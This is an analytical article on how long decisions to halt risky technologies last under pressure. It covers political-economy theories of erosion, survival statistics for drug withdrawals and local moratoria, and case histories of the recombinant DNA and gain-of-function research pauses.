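# How long decisions to halt a risky technology last under pressure

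## Kinds of halt and the ways they end

A halt is a decision by governments, regulators, research funders, companies or scientists to stop developing, funding, selling or using a technology because they judge it dangerous. For example, parliaments have voted to close nuclear power stations, manufacturers have taken medicines off the market, and some AI companies have promised to stop training more capable models if particular danger signs appear. Halts often meet pushback, which is organised pressure to end or weaken them. Pushback can come from users, producers, researchers, courts, politicians or a company's own staff and investors. The durability of a halt is how long it stays in force once pushback begins, and how much of its original scope it keeps.

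Some halts have an exit condition, something that must be true or that someone must have done before the halt ends. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, which can make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had adopted a policy for such work. The policy came out in December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health ended the pause the same day (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). This was not a reversal, which means ending a halt whose exit condition nobody has met or one that its makers meant to be permanent. Belgium's repeal of its nuclear phaseout was a reversal. Parliament passed a law in 2003 to close the country's reactors by 2025 and ban new ones, then repealed it in May 2025, by 102 votes to eight, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had unsettled energy supplies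 (Inayatullah, *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout plan*, 2025).

### Who decides, what stops and whether an end is in sight

Whoever can impose a halt can usually end it. A legislature can repeal its statute by majority vote. A regulator can lift its order, and in many countries producers can ask a court to strike the order down. A research funder controls only its own money. In 2014 the U.S. Government could refuse new grants, but could only encourage scientists with existing or private funding to stop. Companies can withdraw a product without anyone's permission, and can put it back on sale without permission unless a regulator has stepped in. Scientists have little power to compel one another, though they have sometimes stopped together. After two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, researchers observed a year-long moratorium, according to Akst's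 *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

A halt can apply to research, building, sale or use, and different people lose in each case. Stopping research ends scientists' projects, while the public may never learn what it missed. A ban on building mostly disappoints people who planned to build. A ban on sale or use takes away something customers already rely on, so it is likely to provoke more resistance. Belgium's law combined a ban on new nuclear plants with a 40-year limit on the life of existing ones, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*. According to Belga News Agency's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans*, parliament amended the law several times to keep old plants running, well before it gave up the ban on new ones.

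Halts also differ in how they are meant to end. A pause or moratorium is announced as temporary, with or without an end date. A phase-out takes effect in scheduled steps over years. A withdrawal, whether ordered or voluntary, takes a product already in use off the market and often leaves open whether it may return. The wording of a halt matters most when nobody acts. A halt with an end date expires unless its defenders get it renewed, while one with an exit condition continues until its opponents can show that the condition holds.

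### Six endings

| Ending | What happens | Is it a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The halt stays in force with most of its original scope | No |
| Lifted on condition | Someone meets the exit condition and the decider ends the halt | No |
| Restricted return | The technology comes back under limits it did not have before | Only if the exit condition was unmet, or the halt was meant to be permanent |
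| Hollowed out | The halt stays on the books while exemptions let much of the activity go on | Not in form, though the effect can be the same |
| Overturned | A court, a legislature, a new government or the original decider ends the halt regardless of its terms | Yes |
| Lapsed unnoticed | An end date passes, or people stop observing the halt, and nobody takes a decision | No, since nobody decides to end it |

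A case can fit more than one row. Gain-of-function research resumed both on condition and under restriction, because from then on NIH had to send proposals involving the most dangerous enhanced pathogens to a department-level review before funding them.

Hollowing out is the hardest ending to detect because the text of the halt may not change. Exemptions, which let particular projects or users continue, can be a sensible way to relieve pressure on a halt, but enough of them leave it in name only. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied a similar process in six areas of American domestic policy, none of them a technology halt. Most of the reforms he followed lost much of their force after enactment, often without being repealed. In one route, which he called "smothering", the reform remains law while later policies destroy its spirit, as Kelman explained in *How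 to sustain reforms* (2008).

A long halt is not necessarily a good one. Some halts were mistaken, and the people whom a missing technology would have helped are hard to count. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, describes how an official at the US Food and Drug Administration sees the risks. The official fears another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, or approving a drug that turns out to cause cancer, however rarely. The official does not give the same weight to the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. DeLong was writing about drugs awaiting approval, but officials face the same lopsided choice over a withdrawn drug, which gives them a motive to continue a halt after the case for it has weakened.

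### Why halts erode

Most of the pressure from outside the agencies is in the opposite direction. In DeLong's account, Wilson classified the politics of regulation by how widely the costs and benefits are spread. Politics is majoritarian when both are spread across the population, and interest-group when both fall on narrow groups. It is client politics when a few people gain and many bear a small cost each, and entrepreneurial politics when a few bear the costs and many gain a little each.

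A halt usually belongs in the entrepreneurial category. The manufacturer loses sales, the patient loses a treatment, and both know it within the month. The beneficiaries are people who will avoid an illness, or avoid having to leave their homes after an accident, and no one can identify them. Lifting the halt is client politics, because a few people gain at once and everyone else carries a slightly higher risk. DeLong relayed an objection to Wilson's scheme from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This is often true of a new technology, and each side can then describe the distribution in its own favour.

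It is less certain whether ordinary voters add to the pressure. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election returns with disaster spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Newer work by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg points the other way. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up survey in 2023; 69% preferred prevention and 20% relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). They also examined referendums and concluded that people vote accordingly. The two studies measured different things, and people may well favour prevention when asked to choose in a survey or referendum but give an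 incumbent no credit for a flood that did little damage. This evidence does not justify assuming that the public wants precautions dropped, and the organised groups that lose from a halt are a more certain source of pressure.

Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages: a problem the public has not yet noticed, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm, growing awareness of what a solution would cost, declining interest, and a long aftermath in which the problem is neither solved nor prominent. A halt tends to begin in the second stage and then has to last through the other three. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea against 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity did come in bursts, during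 or just after the peak of public concern. But in the policy areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards.

So a halt backed by an office, a budget and staff has some protection when news coverage stops, which a halt based on alarm alone lacks. That protection is partial because, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledged, an organisation can survive unchanged while its policy changes completely.

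### Time inconsistency

A halt can end even if attention never fades and no lobby forms, because the best plan at the outset may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a decision-maker who always makes the best choice available at the moment can get a worse result than one who follows a fixed rule.

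Their example is a flood plain. Suppose society does best if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, the best remaining course is to protect them with expensive dams. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build the dams. But they know the government will want to build them once the houses are up, so they build houses there, and the army engineers then build the dams.

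The general argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of the public, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) the welfare of society. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

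A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count the effect of that promise on x₁:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The additional term is zero only if expected policy doesn't affect people's early decisions, or if those decisions don't affect welfare. Otherwise, waiting to choose a policy gives a worse outcome than committing to one. Kydland and Prescott say that short-sightedness is not the cause. The government in their model weighs the whole future correctly, but it cannot make its successors take account of how their choices affect expectations today.

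The reasoning also applies to halts, although the two economists did not discuss them. Here π₂ is the later decision to keep or lift the halt, and x₁ is what producers and users do in the meantime. They invest in substitutes if they expect the halt to last, but if they expect it to be lifted, they keep the plant in working order and wait. Then, when the decision is due, there is no substitute, the shortage is real, and lifting the halt is reasonable. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration affects expectations immediately, so an election may weaken a halt before the new government changes any policy.

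The usual remedy is a rule made in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set out different responses to different circumstances. A halt with a clear exit condition is a rule of the second kind. Rules still have a drawback when people learn something new after the halt begins, which doesn't happen in the flood-plain example but often does with a real technology. A government that lifts a halt because the danger proved smaller than feared is not being time-inconsistent.

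The people who decide on a halt also have their own careers to consider. Elaine Kamarck, drawing on her time running a government reform programme in the Clinton administration, observed in *Reinventing Reform* that reform is almost always unpopular in the short term and that leaders are often out of power before it produces results. The benefit of a halt may be an accident that never happens, which leaves a former minister with no visible achievement to claim.

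### What makes a reform last

Patashnik found that the reforms that lasted had destroyed the arrangements they replaced and changed the politics around them. His clearest example is airline deregulation. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had defended the old system. The carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, and new airlines invested in routes that suited the new rules. Kelman recounted that reform of government purchasing in the 1990s fared less well. It gained support from career staff and some new suppliers, but the old interest groups remained and members of Congress still had good reason to focus on scandal.

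In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Patashnik said that policies last when they create groups with a stake in them, when firms or consumers make investments that are hard to undo, and when opponents lose their institutional base. He considered it a warning sign when a policy spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large, immediate losses on particular groups. He also said it is hard to build a coalition for public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a lot of good. Most halts distribute benefits and losses in the way he warned about, and it is similarly hard to build a coalition for them.

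Patashnik gave little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, since organised interests understand far better than the public what a law does to them. Programmes are most at risk in their early years. He cited research that put the chance of a US government programme ending outright at about 1% a year. Some 15% ended within twenty years, and those that survived the first ten had better prospects. He therefore advised that legislators could set a short term for a programme that would quickly gain loyal users, but should make one with scattered beneficiaries permanent if possible, or have it run for at least a decade. By that reasoning, putting an end date on a halt is risky. Parliaments can also repeal long-standing laws, as Belgium's did after 22 years.

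These findings are limited because they come from domestic policy in one country. Also, the best example, airline deregulation, removed restrictions and so produced new companies eager to defend it, whereas a halt imposes a restriction. The groups most likely to defend a halt are makers of substitutes and the officials who enforce it, and in some cases neither exists. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complained that analysts rarely ask whether a policy will build or erode its own support once it is in force, and people who design halts have at least as much reason to ask this.

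### Questions to ask of a halt

Six questions help to explain why one halt held and another did not.

- Who could undo it? A single official's signature is easier to obtain than a parliamentary majority, and a halt that several bodies must agree to lift is harder still to end.
- On what terms? Some exit conditions demand evidence that the technology is safe. Others require only that a committee finish its work, which will happen sooner or later whatever the evidence shows.
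- Who was hurt by it, and could they organise? Patients with a serious illness and no other treatment make a different kind of opponent from a company with dozens of other products.
- What substitutes existed? If customers can switch at little cost, many will have lost interest in the old product by the time anyone proposes bringing it back.
- What would restarting cost? A laboratory may need only weeks to resume an experiment. A power company that has dismantled a reactor and let its operators go may decide not to return even if the law allows it.
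- Did rivals stop too? A country or company that halts alone can lose business or military advantage to those that carry on, and it may still be exposed to the danger.

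## How often halts are reversed, and why the counts are uncertain

No one appears to have counted how many halts end in reversal across all technologies. Researchers have counted particular kinds of halt, and others have collected examples of abandoned technologies, but these sources measure different things. Medicines have some of the best records, because regulators publish withdrawals.

### Withdrawn medicines

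*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) was much larger than any earlier review. It draws on World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books to identify products withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected harm to patients. From 644 candidates, it excludes herbal and over-the-counter products, 75 medicines that companies had dropped for commercial reasons, and a few others, leaving 462.

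Only 43 of the 462 withdrawn drugs (9.3%) went off the market worldwide. Another 179 (39%) were withdrawn in one country only, and the remaining 240 in two or more. These figures measure how far withdrawals spread, not how long they lasted. They may also exaggerate disagreement between regulators, because the reviewers didn't know which countries had approved each drug, and a drug sold in only one country can be withdrawn only there. Weak monitoring also affects the counts. Africa had 1.2 withdrawn products per country, compared with 6.2 in Europe. Many withdrawals therefore probably left the drug on sale elsewhere, and a company that still has a factory and foreign customers can more easily bring its product back.

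The review by Onakpoya and colleagues has no count of drugs that returned to the market. It included drugs that had come back, some of them in safer formulations, but analysed only the first withdrawal. Such a count might include the slimming drug dinitrophenol, listed in the review, which left the US market in 1938 and which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to prohibit again in 1986. The review also found that in 71% of cases the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Later research could clear a drug withdrawn on such weak evidence, so some returns would correct a mistake.

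A smaller American list, published in 2010, does count returns. Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, listed 20 drugs that had left the US market for safety reasons and noted that three had later come back for much more restricted use. The list covers only drugs approved from 1993 on, because Public Citizen believed that a 1992 law requiring drug companies to pay for FDA reviews had lowered safety standards. It therefore omits older medicines with long-established users. For three of the listed drugs, the stated time on the market doesn't match the dates given, but this doesn't affect the number of returns.

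Three out of 20 is 15%, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 20 the result is 0.206 ± 0.154, or about 5% to 36%. The true rate of return could be one drug in 20 or more than one in three. All three were also restricted returns, which are not always reversals.

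### Allowing for recent halts

The 15% is likely to be lower than the share of drugs that will eventually return, and a larger sample would not fix this, because recent withdrawals are counted the same way as old ones. The withdrawals on Public Citizen's list run from September 1997 to October 2010. When the list came out shortly afterward, six of the 20 drugs had been off the market for less than five years, and the newest had had no time to return.

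Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stops before the event happens. *Duration models*, an introduction for political scientists, gives the example of patient survival. Researchers can't calculate the average survival time until every patient has died, but they can calculate the median once half have died.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which is common in medical research, also works for halts. Suppose a researcher follows ten halts. Three are reversed, after two, four and eight years. The other seven are still in force after one, one, three, three, five, ten and twelve years. The raw share of reversals is 30%. To apply the method, the researcher takes each reversal in turn, counts the halts that had lasted at least that long, and calculates the share of them that continued past that point. Multiplying these shares gives the survival curve.

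**Invented example: ten halts, three of them reversed**

| Years since the halt began | Halts followed for at least this long | Reversals at this point | Share that survived this point | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 70% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 47% |

In symbols, S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of halts in the second column, dᵢ is the number in the third, and the product runs over every reversal up to time t. A halt that has lasted three years so far counts in the first row and then drops out, because nobody yet knows whether it will last a fourth. By this estimate, 53% of halts are reversed within eight years, far more than the raw 30%, and the median halt lasts eight years. But the last step depends on only three halts, so one different outcome would change it a lot.

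The method assumes that recent halts will follow the same pattern as older ones, which may be wrong if, for example, the newer ones concern products that more people want. Some halts also end because someone met the exit condition, and these can no longer be reversed. Treating them as censored makes reversals look more common than they are, so a careful study would track each kind of ending separately.

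The share of moratoria that have ended is hard to interpret when most of them are recent. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 local moratoria in the United States on data centers, energy projects and cryptocurrency mining, the great majority of them on data centers. As of April 2026, 148 were in force, 24 were pending and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. Excluding the pending ones, about 25% had ended. But 130 of the 213 with a recorded date were from the first four months of 2026, and the median term was 365 days, so few of those 130 could have run their full term by the time of the count.

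The 50 moratoria that ended also did so in different ways. Social Circle, a city in Georgia, replaced its moratorium with permanent permit rules, which is the intended outcome of such a pause. Two Georgia counties, Douglas and Troup, appear to have let theirs expire without new rules. Only the rescinded moratoria could be reversals, and some local governments rescind one simply because the developer has withdrawn. Relying on the original end dates would also understate how long some moratoria lasted, because they were extended. Bommarito recorded 17 extensions across 98 moratoria, and DeKalb County extended a 100-day pause to almost a year.

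### Laws that last and bans that people ignore

The records for laws in general go back much further. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 policies whose results in US state referendums since 1900 were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance plays a large part in votes this close, so the policies that narrowly passed should resemble those that narrowly failed, and a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote itself. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones, many of which had passed at a later attempt.

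This is much more durable than government programmes are by the estimate Patashnik cited. If 1% ended every year, only about 37% would last a century. Part of the difference may come from the definition of survival. Freitas-Groff checked whether a policy, or some version of it, was operating at a given date, so a policy that a state had repealed and later revived would count as in place, and a weakened one might too.

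He thinks this is because interest fades after the vote and politicians leave the matter alone. Policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election. If halts behave the same way, a halt on an obscure technology could last mainly because no one revisits it, while a halt on a popular product would face repeated challenges. But his sample covers policies of every kind, and he warned that he had too few observations in any single policy area to say whether it differs from the rest.

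A halt can also remain law while people ignore it, and a count based on legislation would still record it as fully in force. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from major social media platforms. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026) reports that about 25% of the 14–15-year-olds surveyed four months later were complying. It also found that teenagers wanted two out of three of their peers to comply before they would do so themselves, which makes it difficult for compliance to recover from such a low level.

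### Collections of wider cases

Outside medicine and local planning, the evidence is mostly collected examples. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes the widest collection, which includes abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, weather-control projects and nuclear-powered aircraft. Elsewhere Maas said that his longlist had about 160 candidates and that many needed much more investigation. He rated each candidate for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to AI, and called the ratings subjective.

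Many of the cases on Maas's list were not decisions to stop because of risk. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributed the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, though the limits of early batteries seem a simpler explanation. By his own account, concern about risks, treaty obligations, international standing or public pressure was the real reason in only a few cases. The list is useful for finding causes of restraint, but its total of 160 overstates the number of successful halts.

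Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined a handful of cases more closely. He wanted to test the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's claim that powerful technologies spread by default and that attempts to contain them fail in the long run. Harrison chose technologies that had strong commercial, scientific or strategic support, that people considered dangerous, and that had attracted protest. For each outcome, he estimated how much the protests changed its probability.

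| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of the effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, an earlier geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
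| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, late 1960s | 1–15 |

Harrison called these ranges confidence intervals, but they are his personal judgements after two to four hours of research on each case. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. More importantly, every case ended in some restraint. Choosing such cases is reasonable for answering Suleyman, since a few genuine counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that containment never works. But the cases can't show how often protest succeeds, because the failures are missing. The estimates also concern how halts began, and a single row can hide a reversal. Germany had reversed an earlier phase-out before the Fukushima accident led to the one in the table.

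The research group AI Impacts used a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, then picked promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 more cases that are only plausible and that nobody in the project had investigated.

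AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* puts the potential benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. But most of that benefit would be spread across the world, and no company could collect it. Similarly, faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives during the COVID-19 pandemic without earning the manufacturers much more. According to the article, the temptation in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and this is the main reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to it.

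### How selection changes the answer

The three collections overlap, so they do not independently confirm one another. Geoengineering, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops appear in both Harrison's study and the AI Impacts lists, and Harrison thanked Maas for comments on his draft.

People probably remember reversals better than halts that last, because repealing a ban makes news and keeping it for another year does not. Maas argued in his Verfassungsblog essay that failures of arms control are similarly prominent, while unbuilt weapons end up in footnotes and later readers assume they would never have worked. In a footnote, Harrison mentioned 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, far more cases than he studied. He left them out because the reasons for building them differed from those behind advanced AI. A list of well-known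 episodes would miss most cancellations of this kind.

Including technologies with little demand biases the count in the opposite direction, because halts on them are easy to sustain. The American plan to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes shows how hard such cases are to classify. AI Impacts lists nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case of resisted temptation, but Harrison excluded the programme because he thought rising costs and poor commercial prospects had ended it.

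Removing every unattractive technology from the count would overcorrect, because a halt can itself destroy demand. According to AI Impacts, nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and therefore the learning that had reduced costs. Someone who looks only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear power was never very attractive.

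An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a list contains 20 halts, of which eight were reversed and 12 held, so the raw share of reversals is 40%. If a reversed halt is twice as likely as a lasting one to get onto the list, the eight should count as four, and the share falls to 4 of 16, or 25%. If instead half of the 12 lasting halts concerned technologies that nobody wanted, leaving those out raises the share to 8 of 14, or 57%. Making both corrections gives 40% again, but only because they happen to cancel out with these numbers.

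A better count would start from a list of halts compiled as they began, before anyone knew how they would end. Bommarito's inventory comes fairly close for local moratoria, because it includes recent and pending ones as well as those that have ended. Once the 2026 moratoria pass their first end dates, researchers could use it to draw a survival curve.

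## Terms for lifting a halt: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The terms for lifting a halt help determine what replaces it. A procedural exit condition requires someone to finish a task, such as writing a policy or setting up a committee. A substantive exit condition requires something to be true of the technology, such as that a hazard has proved small or a safeguard works. Biologists and their funding agencies have used both kinds since 1974.

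### From a moratorium to graded rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other involved genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Meeting either of these substantive conditions would be enough, but the letter named no one to decide whether researchers had done so.

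About 140 people, most of them biologists, made that decision at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They had little new evidence about the hazards, so they relied mainly on containment. They agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions that matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and a short list of prohibited experiments. The accidents people had feared did not happen, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

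Recombinant DNA research resumed under restrictions that loosened as evidence came in. Because the rules were graded by risk, NIH could free the low-risk experiments and keep strict controls on the rest before the whole dispute was settled. A weakness of the arrangement was that many of the people judging the risk wanted to do the experiments themselves, and at Asilomar they concentrated on accidents and largely left aside deliberate misuse.

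The guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding half a century after the moratorium ended. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including natural disease-causing agents, while reducing the requirements for low-risk research. Research institutions would also have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026).

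### The voluntary halt on H5N1 research

In 2014, the U.S. government defined gain of function as any change to a biological agent that gives it a new or enhanced activity. The dispute concerns the small part of gain-of-function research that makes a pathogen able to spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In January 2012, researchers promised to halt H5N1 bird flu transmission studies for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. They set no safety test for lifting it. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that they wanted to give the scientific community time to consider the issue. When they ended the halt in January 2013, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

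The next month, the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, introduced an extra review for proposals likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread through the air among mammals. Reviewers had to weigh the scientific and public health benefits against the risks of accident and misuse, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies*, published by ASPR, the department's preparedness office. The new requirements pleased many people but disappointed some advocates of tougher oversight, Malakoff and Enserink reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (2013). The extra review covered only H5N1, and within two years the government decided that this was not enough.

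### What the 2014 pause covered

In the summer of 2014, several US government laboratories reported accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have been exposed to live anthrax, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus, and the CDC disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Global Pandemics* (2022), a briefing for Congress, that these accidents were unrelated to the disputed H5N1 studies. But the accidents made it harder to trust assurances about containment, and the government gave them as its reason for pausing funding on 17 October.

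The pause applied to any project that seemed reasonably likely to make an influenza, SARS or MERS virus more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes, or tests of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to strengthen the virus. Flu surveillance continued. Scientists with existing grants could choose whether to stop, but the government halted ongoing work it funded by contract.

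NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the lead scientists asking them to check. Exemptions depended on the need for the research rather than its safety. The head of a funding agency could grant one by declaring in writing that the project was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Seven of the 18 projects received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

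Some of the scientists who did have to stop suffered only a moderate setback. Two of the projects kept their awards and redirected the money to other research, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. Together, the exemptions and the redirected money probably reduced the number of laboratories with a strong reason to fight the pause.

### The arguments for and against the research

Supporters of the research argued that it helps scientists understand how viruses evolve, which improves surveillance and the development of vaccines and drugs. They believed laboratories could do it safely with the right precautions. Opponents thought the risks outweighed any benefit and wanted researchers to consider safer experiments instead.

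The two sides disagreed widely about the chance of a disaster. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this kind of work at one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% risk of starting a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose group had carried out one of the ferret studies, calculated that the comparable event at his own laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's figure. With experts so divided, nobody could have shown to most people's satisfaction that the risk had fallen below an agreed level.

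The government did not ask anyone to show this. It needed only a new policy, which it planned to base on advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, and on public discussion at two symposia. It expected the process to take 12 months, but HHS lifted its pause after 38.

In January 2017 the White House published guidance for reviewing risky proposals, and any department that adopted a review along those lines could lift its own pause on gain-of-function research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did so that December with a framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Four years later, the Congressional Research Service found that HHS was apparently the only department to have set up such a review and was the only one that had reported funding gain-of-function research.

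### Four reviews in seven years

P3CO applied to research likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework covered every kind of pathogen, whereas the pause had covered only three kinds of virus. But its threshold was higher, so it could exclude a modest strengthening of a mild flu virus, which the pause would have covered.

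Each proposal first went through NIH's normal scientific review. According to NIH, if the reviewers noticed that a proposal might involve an enhanced pathogen, they recorded this but did not let it affect their scores. NIH staff then decided whether the proposal came under P3CO. If it did, a committee at HHS judged it against eight criteria, including whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The committee could find the research acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable with changes to the experiments or the safeguards. NIH made the final decision.

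Only four projects reached the committee between December 2017 and 2024. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had chosen to fund in 2013 and that the 2014 pause had interrupted. NIH referred them in 2018, the committee accepted them with changes that became terms of the awards, and their funding was available again in 2019. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the committee found the enhanced-pathogen work in both unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the remaining parts of the 2019 project and nothing from the 2024 one. The Congressional Research Service had described the 2019 project as approved with extra safeguards, but ASPR, part of the department that did the review, lists the project's risky portion as refused.

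The committee turned down half of the cases it reviewed, but it could review only those that NIH sent. The small number of cases has several possible explanations. Research of this kind may be rare. Scientists may have avoided proposing it, or withdrawn their proposals when they learned of the extra review; the Congressional Research Service could find no public data on withdrawals. Or NIH may have read the definition too narrowly. The best-known dispute over whether NIH read the rules too narrowly concerns a study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Critics said that both the pause and P3CO should have applied to the study, and NIH maintained that it met neither set of criteria.

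From the start, Klotz and Koblentz, two members of a scientists' group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wanted a stronger review process, though they called the framework's principles reasonable. Their concern was justified, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the committee would see it.

### Did the exit condition test the risk?

HHS could end the 2014 pause by adopting a policy that followed the White House guidance, even if that policy was weak and laboratories had become no safer since the accidents.

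But the policy itself contained substantive tests. The pause had stopped a whole category of research, whether or not a particular experiment was worth its risk. Under P3CO, the government weighed the risk of each covered project against its value when deciding on the grant. This is a reasonable way to handle research whose risks vary greatly, provided that someone reliable decides which projects get the closer look. P3CO was less thorough in making that selection than the recombinant DNA guidelines, which sorted a whole field of experiments into levels of risk and left fewer of them to an official's discretion.

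A procedural condition also has some advantages, which apply equally to OpenAI's conditions for resuming training. Everyone can see whether a policy exists, while a dispute over whether a risk is low enough may never end. Researchers can plan around a process with a known end, and may resist it less. The danger is that officials under pressure to end a halt will treat completing the process as the goal, because they can finish a document faster than they can establish that a laboratory will not have an accident.

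The pause may also have given the government a reason to finish its policy, which disappeared once funding resumed. The government took about three years to write P3CO while the pause was in force. In January 2020, officials asked the biosecurity board to re-examine P3CO and expected its recommendations by spring 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the board's work, and a new policy did not appear until May 2024, more than six years after P3CO.

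### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

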